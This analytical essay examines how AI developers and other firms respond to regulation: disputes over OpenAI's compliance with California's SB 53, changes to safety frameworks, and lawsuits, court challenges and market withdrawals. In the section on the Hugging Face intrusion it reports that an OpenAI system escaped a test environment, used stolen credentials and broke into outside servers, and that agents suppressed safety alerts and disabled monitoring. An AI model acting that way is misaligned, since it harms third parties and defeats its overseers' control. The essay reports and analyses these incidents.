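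The first public dispute over this arrangement began a few weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

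OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In the model's safety report, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its internal safety group.

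Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. But a top rank only shows that a model is more autonomous than its rivals, and OpenAI's threshold may be higher than any of these models had reached.

OpenAI explained what it meant when the other reading would have delayed a product, though SB 53 would have let it correct the wording beforehand. The wording may still have been an honest drafting mistake, and the people who wrote it may know what they meant. If staff had been applying the autonomy condition all along, earlier internal documents should mention it, and the attorney general could ask for them. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the violation remains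 an allegation.

A second complaint followed in September. By then OpenAI had also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the company promised to assign each new model a tier from one to three in every category. They found no tiers in the reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said contained no assessment of loss of control.

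OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The company may have assigned the tiers internally, which would answer a charge that it ignored its framework. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments that their frameworks call for. This dispute depends less on interpreting an ambiguous phrase than the February one did, because whether the assessments exist is a factual question, and the attorney general can demand to see them.

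### How the frameworks changed in 2025 and 2026

A developer that expects to miss a commitment can change it first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all revised their frameworks in these two years, sometimes making them stricter. The table lists the most relevant changes.

| Company and date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Its use of the framework's precautions may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Precautions protect society only if all the relevant developers take them |
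| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is no longer a category that it must assess before release | It would handle persuasion through rules on how people use its products |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | A rival's release could change the overall level of risk |
| Google, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation and expands its treatment of models that might resist human control | More capable models could bring these risks |
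| Anthropic, February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause; the new policy contains risk reports and external review | Stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Adds a second framework with risk tiers, including for manipulation and loss of control | Laws required a public document on specific duties |

OpenAI voluntarily dropped manipulation as a risk category and later restored it when a regulator expected it. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Thirteen months later, its new framework included harmful manipulation as one of four categories, the same four listed in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. OpenAI describes the framework as a response to "specific regulatory obligations". It may have been right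 the first time that usage rules handled the problem better. Restoring the category is evidence that OpenAI was willing to comply, but hardly any evidence that it had changed its mind about the danger.

Anthropic's change was larger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrew its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the promise also covered deployment. Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

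This explanation is somewhat persuasive, because if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the pause may leave the world no safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and a section on outside review of the company's risk reports. An imitator could have dropped the pause without taking on that work.

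However, competitors existed when Anthropic first made the promise in 2023. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had never described it as depending on other companies, and argued that if it always had, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's promises were worth anything. A milder conclusion is that a promise to make a large sacrifice alone is fragile, even when the company means it. The original commitment still indicated what Anthropic would do while a pause looked unlikely.

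All three companies now refer to competitors in their frameworks. A conditional promise is not necessarily empty. Suppose two developers would each delay a risky model if the other did, and would each release it otherwise. Delaying together and releasing together are then both stable, and a law that binds both developers can move them from releasing to delaying. A developer can therefore back up its conditional promise by supporting such a law.

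Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their voluntary policies from the documents they offer regulators. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its separate policy, calling it "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". The separation has an innocent purpose, since lawyers and engineers need different documents. It also lets a company keep its most ambitious promises in a document that officials can't enforce as an SB 53 framework, although the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may still cover them.

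Frequent revision makes commitments harder to check. Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. A company that learns quickly should update its policy often, so outsiders can't judge its sincerity by the number of versions. They need to compare each change with the release calendar. Loosening a clause shortly before a model would have failed it is suspicious, while tightening one shortly before an expensive release is good evidence of sincerity.

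### The European code of practice

Under the EU's code of practice, companies can accept a common text or write their own. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the full code in 2025, though Google warned that the act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected in particular to the copyright terms. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

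Signing adds little burden, because the act binds every provider whether or not it signs. The European Commission also promised signatories less paperwork and more predictable enforcement, so a developer that only wanted to appear committed to safety had good reasons to sign. Meta's refusal is weak evidence about safety too. Meta gave up those benefits and exposed itself to more questions from the Commission, perhaps because it expected that defending its own methods would take less work, or because it objected to the code on principle. xAI's partial signature is more informative, because xAI could judge the chapters separately. It accepted the safety chapter and rejected the copyright chapter, which suggests that it found the copyright terms more burdensome. This does not show that xAI cared much about safety, since the safety chapter may have required little that it was not already planning.

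The Commission gained its power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, but that date is not a good test of compliance because companies did not all have to demonstrate it then. The Commission begins with private technical discussions, so outsiders can have no way to tell cooperation from quiet resistance. Models already on the market in August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's May 2026 framework is one of the few visible preparations, and the missing risk tiers show that a published document can fall far short of proving that a company follows it.

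### OpenAI and the states

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company said its system had left a supposedly isolated test environment, used stolen credentials and exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. The remaining dispute is over whether OpenAI was negligent and whether it misled the public about its precautions.

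Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI in August, contending that the model had operated without adequate safeguards or oversight (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, the statute behind the order against Apple (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

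Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough monitoring and deceived people about its safety. He blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and he called the intrusion one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He wants a court to change the company's practices and take any profits from them. No court has ruled on these claims.

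Replying for OpenAI, spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a system for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, but objected that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had found. In August, the company had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

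A sincere company would probably do all of this after such an accident, but so would an imitator that expected a lawsuit, since visible repairs help in negotiations and may persuade a judge that no order is necessary. It became harder to attribute the repairs to sincerity alone once the states began asking questions. OpenAI would give better evidence of sincerity by making a burdensome change to its testing and keeping it after the cases end.

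The company's disclosures deserve more weight than its repairs. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had suppressed safety alerts and disabled monitoring, along with its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He accuses the company of a lack of transparency while relying partly on what it chose to publish. If plaintiffs can use voluntary disclosures, publishing them carries more legal risk than it appears to, and a company that is only imitating openness has a stronger reason to stop. OpenAI's conduct after November 2026 is therefore more informative than its conduct before. If it keeps publishing such incidents while the suit is pending, that will be fairly good evidence of openness. A sudden silence would be ambiguous, because defence lawyers usually advise it.

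Eight other states had sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages of text. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety for harmful products. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and collected children's data without proper consent. They also cite the Hugging Face intrusion, and Iowa makes the testing of autonomous agents a separate claim. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, explains that the states want civil penalties, the deletion of data and orders that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adds specific safeguards.

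OpenAI pointed to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls and stronger protections that it had introduced in August. It may have acted because it cared about teenagers or because Florida had sued it in June; the dates fit either explanation. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all concern events before the new version's release. But in October the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the version's protections did not work as intended. OpenAI may have complied only minimally, or these could be the ordinary faults of a new product. How quickly OpenAI fixes them would help show which.

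The company also told the states that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It has a point, because a lawsuit against a single developer doesn't show how its rivals would have behaved under the same pressure. However, Zweifel-Keegan cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, sent both OpenAI and Anthropic requests of more than 50 pages about their security incidents and safeguards. If the answers become public, outsiders will be able to compare how promptly and fully the two companies responded to the same regulator.

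## Challenging the rule in court

Unlike OpenAI, which was sued, a company that goes to court to stop a rule has chosen to litigate, and that choice shows roughly how much it wants to escape the rule. Suppose a hypothetical case costs $3 million and has a 30 percent chance of success. A company that files must value escaping the rule at $10 million or more, because 30 percent of $10 million is $3 million. But if filing also suspends the rule for a year, and the suspension saves the company $4 million, the case is worth filing even if the company is sure to lose. In both cases, the decision to file doesn't show why the company wants to escape the rule.

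A company's legal complaint is a poor guide to why it opposes a rule. American courts don't strike down a law for being unwise, so lawyers have to recast the company's objection as a claim that the law violates the constitution or exceeds the powers of the body that made it. A company that finds disclosure expensive, for example, will argue that it has a right not to speak. Still, what should satisfy a company depends on which objection it sincerely holds.

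| The company objects to | What should satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The goal | Only the end of the rule |
| The means | A better-drafted rule with the same goal |
| The regulator's authority | The same rule from a body with the power to make it |
| Compelled speech | A duty to take the precaution without publishing anything about it |

A sincere company could sue on any of the last three grounds. If a law required developers to publish their tests for dangerous abilities in enough detail for anyone to repeat them, a company that cared about safety would have a good reason to try to block it. A company can even sue to defend a precaution, as Anthropic did in its 2026 suits against the Pentagon.

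How a company sues is better evidence of its commitment to safety than whether it sues. If it objects to one clause, it can ask the court to block that clause and leave the rest. If it fears serious harm, it should file early enough for a judge to consider the case properly. A company that shares the rule's goal should have another way of reaching it, preferably one it already funds, since a promise in a legal brief is easy to make. It can also comply while it waits for a ruling.

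Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued three states in seven months.

| Law | What it regulates | xAI sued | Days before the law was due to start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Publishing summaries of training data | 29 December 2025 | 3 | Injunction denied; appeal argued |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring | 9 April 2026 | 82 | Law replaced; case on hold |
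| Minnesota HF 1606 | Tools that add nudity to pictures of people | 27 July 2026 | 5 | Injunction denied; xAI has appealed |

### California's law on training data

AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, its size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which is also the basis of the Apple and OpenAI cases.

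xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out three arguments. The company treats the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, as trade secrets. A trade secret loses its value once everyone knows it, so xAI argued that forced publication takes its property without the compensation the constitution requires. It also argued that the law compels speech and favours some viewpoints, because it exempts models built for security, aviation and national defence. Finally, it called the law too vague, since nobody could tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

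Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. In extracts reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the constitution protects less strongly. For example, a customer might reasonably want to know whether a model had learned from medical data. He also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" easily throughout its own complaint. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use to customers or that the law required more than necessary. The claim was therefore serious, even though xAI had not shown that it was likely to succeed.

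xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

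xAI sought broader relief than its complaint about secrets called for. Its motion implied that yes-or-no answers on some topics, such as whether the data included personal information, would reveal nothing valuable. xAI could have asked the court to block only the disclosure requirements that threatened its secrets, but it asked for an order against enforcing any of the act.

xAI does better on the other tests. It offered an alternative that it was already publishing, its model cards, which report how its models perform on evaluations such as one for political bias. But the cards serve a different goal from the law's, because an artist or a patient could not learn from them whether xAI had used their data. xAI also posted a limited disclosure the day after it sued, "as a precaution". The disclosure names only broad groups of data, such as public internet material, but OpenAI's is similarly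 general. xAI therefore seems to have complied about as fully as OpenAI, which posted its summary without challenging the law.

If such general summaries are enough, the suit protects very little. California's lawyers contend that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. But xAI warned in its motion of a "material risk" that the state would find its limited disclosure insufficient, so the company may want certainty. A binding assurance that its existing summary was sufficient would test this by settling the worry about trade secrets. If xAI sued only to protect them, it should accept the assurance and drop the case.

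xAI might also fear copyright owners more than competitors. A named source and a collection date can help an illustrator work out whether a model was trained on their drawings. xAI had already refused the copyright chapter of the European code of practice while signing the safety chapter, which fits this explanation slightly better than a general dislike of regulation.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

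SB 24-205 required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and healthcare, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Such discrimination included unlawful differences, intended or not, in how a system affected groups defined by race, sex, age and other characteristics. Developers also had to disclose how they assessed and reduced the risk.

Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes four grounds for xAI's suit. The company argued that the law violated its freedom of speech, because complying would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model" to express the state's view of fairness. It objected that the law covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident, and so regulated business in other states. It called terms such as "reasonable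 care" too vague. It also argued that exempting systems that increase diversity or redress past discrimination treated people unequally by race and other characteristics.

On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was intervening on xAI's side. It argued that holding developers liable for unintended statistical differences would push them to discriminate deliberately to even out the results, and that the law's diversity exemption authorised discrimination outright. The intervention is evidence of the administration's priorities rather than xAI's, but it affects how to interpret xAI's decision to sue. A company with a powerful ally has a better chance of winning and will file over a smaller grievance. Although xAI filed two weeks before the department joined, it could have expected help, because President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had already criticised Colorado's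 law and created a task force to challenge such laws.

The court never ruled on any of these claims. Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, joined xAI in asking for a pause. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes their joint motion, in which Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the law or any replacement until he had finished writing the rules for it. Magistrate Judge Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) made this binding on 27 April. The state may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI must make that request within 28 days of the final rules.

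Less than three weeks later, on 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law eliminated the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also left out the bias audits and the diversity exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

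Colorado's governor and legislators were trying to change the law long before xAI sued, so the timing of the repeal is weak evidence that the suit caused it. Argento and Gordon, of the law firm Littler, write that Governor Polis signed the original act "with reservations" and asked legislators to amend it. Legislators failed to agree on changes in August 2025 and postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. On 17 March 2026, 23 days before xAI sued, a working group convened by Polis proposed a replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) reports that the replacement would remove the audits, and that Polis said the group's technology industry and consumer members backed it unanimously. The suit may have put more pressure on legislators to finish. The repeal also removed the diversity exemption, as the Justice Department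 wanted, but probably because a law with no duty to prevent discrimination doesn't need exemptions from that duty.

xAI did gain a court order in place of an official's stated intention. The difference matters to businesses. In October, Weiser's department said it would focus enforcement of the new law on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future decisions. The April order does bind the attorney general while it lasts, and its wording extends to the replacement law.

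Suing while legislators were rewriting the law is consistent with two motives. xAI may have wanted protection in case the rewrite failed, as an earlier attempt had, before the law was due to start in June. Or it may have wanted a precedent that would deter other states. Its response to the new law, which relies mainly on transparency and takes effect on 1 January 2027, will help distinguish them. If xAI drops the case once the rules are final, it probably objected to the duty to prevent discrimination. If it challenges a law that mostly requires notices, its objection is much broader.

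### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars owners of websites, apps and other software from letting users create realistic nude or sexual alterations of people's pictures, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Constantin (2026), in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, reports that xAI objects to the law's strict liability, which makes a company responsible whether or not it knew what a user was doing. xAI said its policies already forbid sexualised images of real people without their consent, and argued that the ban violates the First Amendment.

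This could be a sincere objection to the means. Suppose users try to create such images a million times in a year and a company's filters stop 99.99 percent of the attempts. The remaining 100 images could cost the company $50 million. (The numbers of attempts and failures are invented.) A company in that position might shut down its image tool in Minnesota, even for harmless uses. xAI stressed those uses. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) quotes xAI's example of kindergarten teachers making dinosaur colouring pages.

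However, a written policy is weak evidence that a safeguard works. In January 2026, regulators in several countries opened investigations after Grok produced sexualised images of real people at users' request. xAI's wish to block the entire ban is not very revealing, because a court can usually stop a law but cannot add a defence for companies with good filters. Legislators could add one, and xAI's account would be much more convincing if the company gave them a draft that set a demanding standard for those filters.

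On 31 July the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused xAI a temporary order, noting that the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed and that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that the ban went further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the industry, but it took no side on the injunction. Judge Donovan Frank denied the injunction on 4 September, mainly because of the delay and the lack of irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional argument, and that the company appealed the same day.

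xAI had sued at the last moment in California too. It may have hoped that a deadline would push judges to act, or it may not have expected the laws to do it much immediate harm. Neither explanation fits well with its claims of urgency. How reliably Grok refuses these requests during the appeal, while the ban is in force, will be better evidence of xAI's attitude to the problem than its briefs.

### What the tobacco companies did after winning

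Winning a case can test a company's stated objection, because it removes the obstacle the company complained about. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. It also restricted how companies could sell and advertise cigarettes to minors. Brown & Williamson and other cigarette companies sued, arguing that Congress had never given the FDA power over tobacco.

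In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that if the FDA's statute covered cigarettes, the agency would have to ban them as unsafe, but Congress had passed several laws on the assumption that they would stay on sale. She accepted that smoking was a grave threat to public health, but the decision was only about who could regulate cigarettes.

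The FDA's restrictions lapsed, and the agency had no authority over ordinary cigarettes for nine years. During that time the companies went on selling "light" brands, which Judge Kessler found they had marketed deceptively. In June 2009 Congress gave the FDA that authority. A company that had objected only to the agency's lack of authority should have accepted the new law. Philip Morris supported it, though as the market leader it also stood to gain from limits on its rivals' advertising. R.J. Reynolds, which had combined with Brown & Williamson's American business in 2004, opposed it. Within three months, with the question of the FDA's authority settled, Reynolds and several other companies were back in court, this time arguing that the marketing limits violated their freedom of speech.

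The same test applies to xAI's claim that Colorado was regulating business beyond its borders, a problem that would disappear if Congress passed the same law. Its free-speech claims, however, would apply to Congress as much as to a state. If xAI opposed a similar federal law, its complaint about Colorado's reach would look like the tobacco companies' complaint about the FDA.

### What the suits reveal about xAI

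xAI is unusually willing to sue, and it places a high value on keeping its training data private and on deciding for itself what Grok produces. The three cases are not three independent pieces of evidence, because the same few people probably approved them all. They also say very little about how xAI ranks catastrophic risk against profit. AB 2013 is about transparency for customers, SB 24-205 was about fairness, and HF 1606 is about sexual abuse. A company could fight all three and still take great care to prevent its models from helping someone build a weapon. It could also neglect both kinds of harm.

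California's SB 53 took effect on the same day as AB 2013 and, unlike AB 2013, addresses catastrophic risk. xAI's suit in California did not challenge SB 53, but this is only slight evidence that xAI accepts the law, because SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework and so gives xAI less to object to.

The California appeal could still affect safety laws such as SB 53, which also makes companies publish information they might prefer to keep private. If the Ninth Circuit applied the strictest free-speech test to AB 2013, as xAI wants, developers would have a stronger argument against SB 53's reports. A company that wanted to protect its datasets without endangering those reports could rely on its trade-secret claim alone. Lawyers usually make every argument they have, so xAI's use of both claims is only weak evidence that it is indifferent to the reports. Using a victory over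 AB 2013 to attack SB 53 would be much stronger evidence.

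## Threatening to leave, withdrawing and relocating

A company that wants neither to obey a rule nor to fight it in court can try to avoid being subject to it. People use the word "leaving" for several ways of doing this. A company can say that it might leave, withhold a product or a single feature from the place that made the rule, change only its legal domicile or customer contracts, or move its staff and computers.

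A company risks almost nothing by threatening to leave until it names a date and something it would lose. A statement like "We may have to reconsider our presence" doesn't commit it to anything. If a company says it will switch off its app on Monday unless a vote goes its way, everyone can check that day whether the app still works. If the company was bluffing, people will be less likely to believe its next threat.

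A real withdrawal shows that the company preferred to go, at least for a while. It may have found the rule too expensive, but it may also have been bargaining. Suppose a company earns $40 million a year in a city and a new rule would cost it $10 million a year. Leaving for good would give up $30 million a year that it could have earned while complying. But suppose that staying away for one year raises the chance that the state will cancel the rule by 50 percentage points, and that cancellation would save the company $10 million a year for the following ten years. The expected gain is $50 million, against $30 million for the year away, so the company should leave even though it could easily afford to comply. (These numbers are invented.)

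Neither motive implies indifference to safety. A company could also withdraw because it thinks the rule itself would make its product dangerous.

### Uber and Lyft in Austin

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing companies to check their drivers' fingerprints, as taxi companies already had to. Uber and Lyft gathered signatures to force a public vote and spent nearly $9 million on the campaign, according to The Texas Tribune (2017). They argued that their own background checks were good enough, and that fingerprint records can include arrests that never led to a conviction. *State Legislation Forces Austin to Lift Ban on Lyft and Uber* (Dawid, 2017) reports that 56 percent of voters rejected the companies' proposal on 7 May 2016. Both companies had warned that they would leave if they lost, and both stopped service within days.

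The companies carried out this costly threat, but their departure is poor evidence that they couldn't tolerate fingerprinting. The Texas Tribune noted that Uber stayed in Houston, which also required it. Several start-ups moved into Austin and agreed to follow the city's rules, but a start-up with few drivers can tolerate slower recruitment more easily than Uber can, so their compliance doesn't show how much the rule would have hurt Uber. Uber's decision to stay in Houston is stronger evidence that it could accept the requirement, although it had more to lose by leaving a bigger city.

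How the dispute ended fits bargaining better. Lyft had said for months that it would relaunch in Austin as soon as Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 100, a bill that replaced local ride-hailing rules with a milder state law. He signed it on 29 May 2017, and the companies came back that day. The companies' absence had become an argument for overriding the city, and the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies* (2017) quotes him complaining that a patchwork of rules was "forcing businesses out of the Lone Star State".

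### Meta's block on Canadian news

Canada's Online News Act requires the largest online platforms to pay publishers for news. When the bill received royal assent in June 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, confirmed that it would block news in Canada, according to the law professor Michael Geist. It began doing so that August. Meta's record made the threat believable. Facebook blocked news in Australia in 2021 over a similar law and restored it after the government amended the law, according to GZERO Media's *Meta makes good on news blackout threat*.

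Google also threatened to remove Canadian news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay about C$100 million a year and kept its links. Both companies faced the same act. Losing news would have made Google's search engine worse, whereas Meta said news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Reuters reported that Canadians used Facebook about as much in the first weeks of the block as before it. Meta therefore gave up very little by blocking news, and its willingness to do so shows mainly that news was worth less to it than the payments.

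The block has now lasted more than three years. In January 2026 the Canadian government said it had "no intention" of repealing or changing the act, according to Osman and Patriquin's *Ottawa won’t change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (2026), while Global News' *Ottawa, Meta remain in talks to restore news after ban* found it open to a deal with Meta. By then the United States had named the act as a trade irritant. On 4 November Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told *Politico* that she hoped to restore news by the end of the year and that trade talks between the two countries would "very likely" resolve the matter. Murray's *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains* (2026) described the talks with Meta as preliminary. The government's position may be weakening. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*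 (2026) notes that the minister responsible, Marc Miller, conspicuously failed to endorse the act that month and said that it and a related law "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would".

Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, reads Curran's remark as a pressure tactic and doubts that Meta will ever allow news links if it has to pay for them. Offering Meta a very low fee would test this. Meta should accept if it objects only to the price, but should refuse even a token payment if it wants to avoid a precedent that other countries could copy.

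### Changing the legal domicile

In the spring of 2018 Facebook rewrote its terms of service to move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American parent. The Irish contracts would have brought them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. TechRadar's *Facebook will move the data of 1.5 billion users* reports that the change affected about 70 percent of Facebook's users and was due to finish before the law took effect on 25 May.

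The change made no difference to how anyone's account worked the next day, and Facebook lost no customers over it. Facebook told Reuters that it applied "the same privacy protections everywhere", and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said it would apply the European law globally "in spirit". If both statements were true, the main thing that changed was who could enforce the protections. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR* explains that the users could no longer complain to Ireland's data protection regulator. The move reduced the number of people whose treatment could lead to a fine, though the maximum fine was still 4 percent of worldwide turnover, or about $1.6 billion for Facebook. This is evidence against Facebook's sincerity, since a company confident of keeping its promise had little to fear from letting a regulator check. The evidence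 is only moderate, because a careful company might have done the same to avoid answering to two legal systems over one user in Brazil.

Philip Morris moved the shares in its Australian business rather than contracts. On 29 April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain cigarette packaging, without logos or brand colours. At the time, the group held the business through Switzerland, which had no investment treaty with Australia. On 23 February 2011 it transferred the shares to Philip Morris Asia, its company in Hong Kong, which did have a treaty (the law firm Dorsey, 2016). The company served its formal notice of arbitration on 21 November 2011, the day Parliament passed the law (Williams, 2016, *Philip Morris v Australia award released*).

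The tribunal dismissed the claim in December 2015 without deciding whether plain packaging was lawful under the treaty. According to Tobacco Control Laws, it found that the main and perhaps only purpose of the restructuring was to gain the treaty's protection for this dispute, and it called the claim an abuse of rights. The decisive fact was that the company had reorganised when it could already foresee the dispute. Philip Morris kept selling cigarettes in Australia throughout, which shows that a company that relocates on paper may intend to stay and contest the law.

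### OpenAI in Italy and the wider EU

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI obeyed by taking ChatGPT offline in Italy, so this withdrawal was not voluntary. Two weeks later, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out what OpenAI would have to do by 30 April to return, and OpenAI could then choose whether to do it.

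OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about how it used people's data, let users and non-users object to training on that data, offer ways to correct or delete false statements about people, and ask users their age. It restored the service on 28 April. Cyprus Mail (2023) lists a more visible privacy policy and a new form for objecting among the changes, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI made the changes across Europe. Italy alone could not have required changes outside its borders, so this is some evidence that OpenAI was willing to make them, though regulators elsewhere in Europe were also looking at ChatGPT and OpenAI had good reason to act before they did.

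The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models without an adequate legal basis and had failed to carry out an earlier publicity campaign, due by 15 May 2023. OpenAI had met the conditions for restoring ChatGPT within about two weeks, but if the Garante was right, the company was less diligent about a duty due later.

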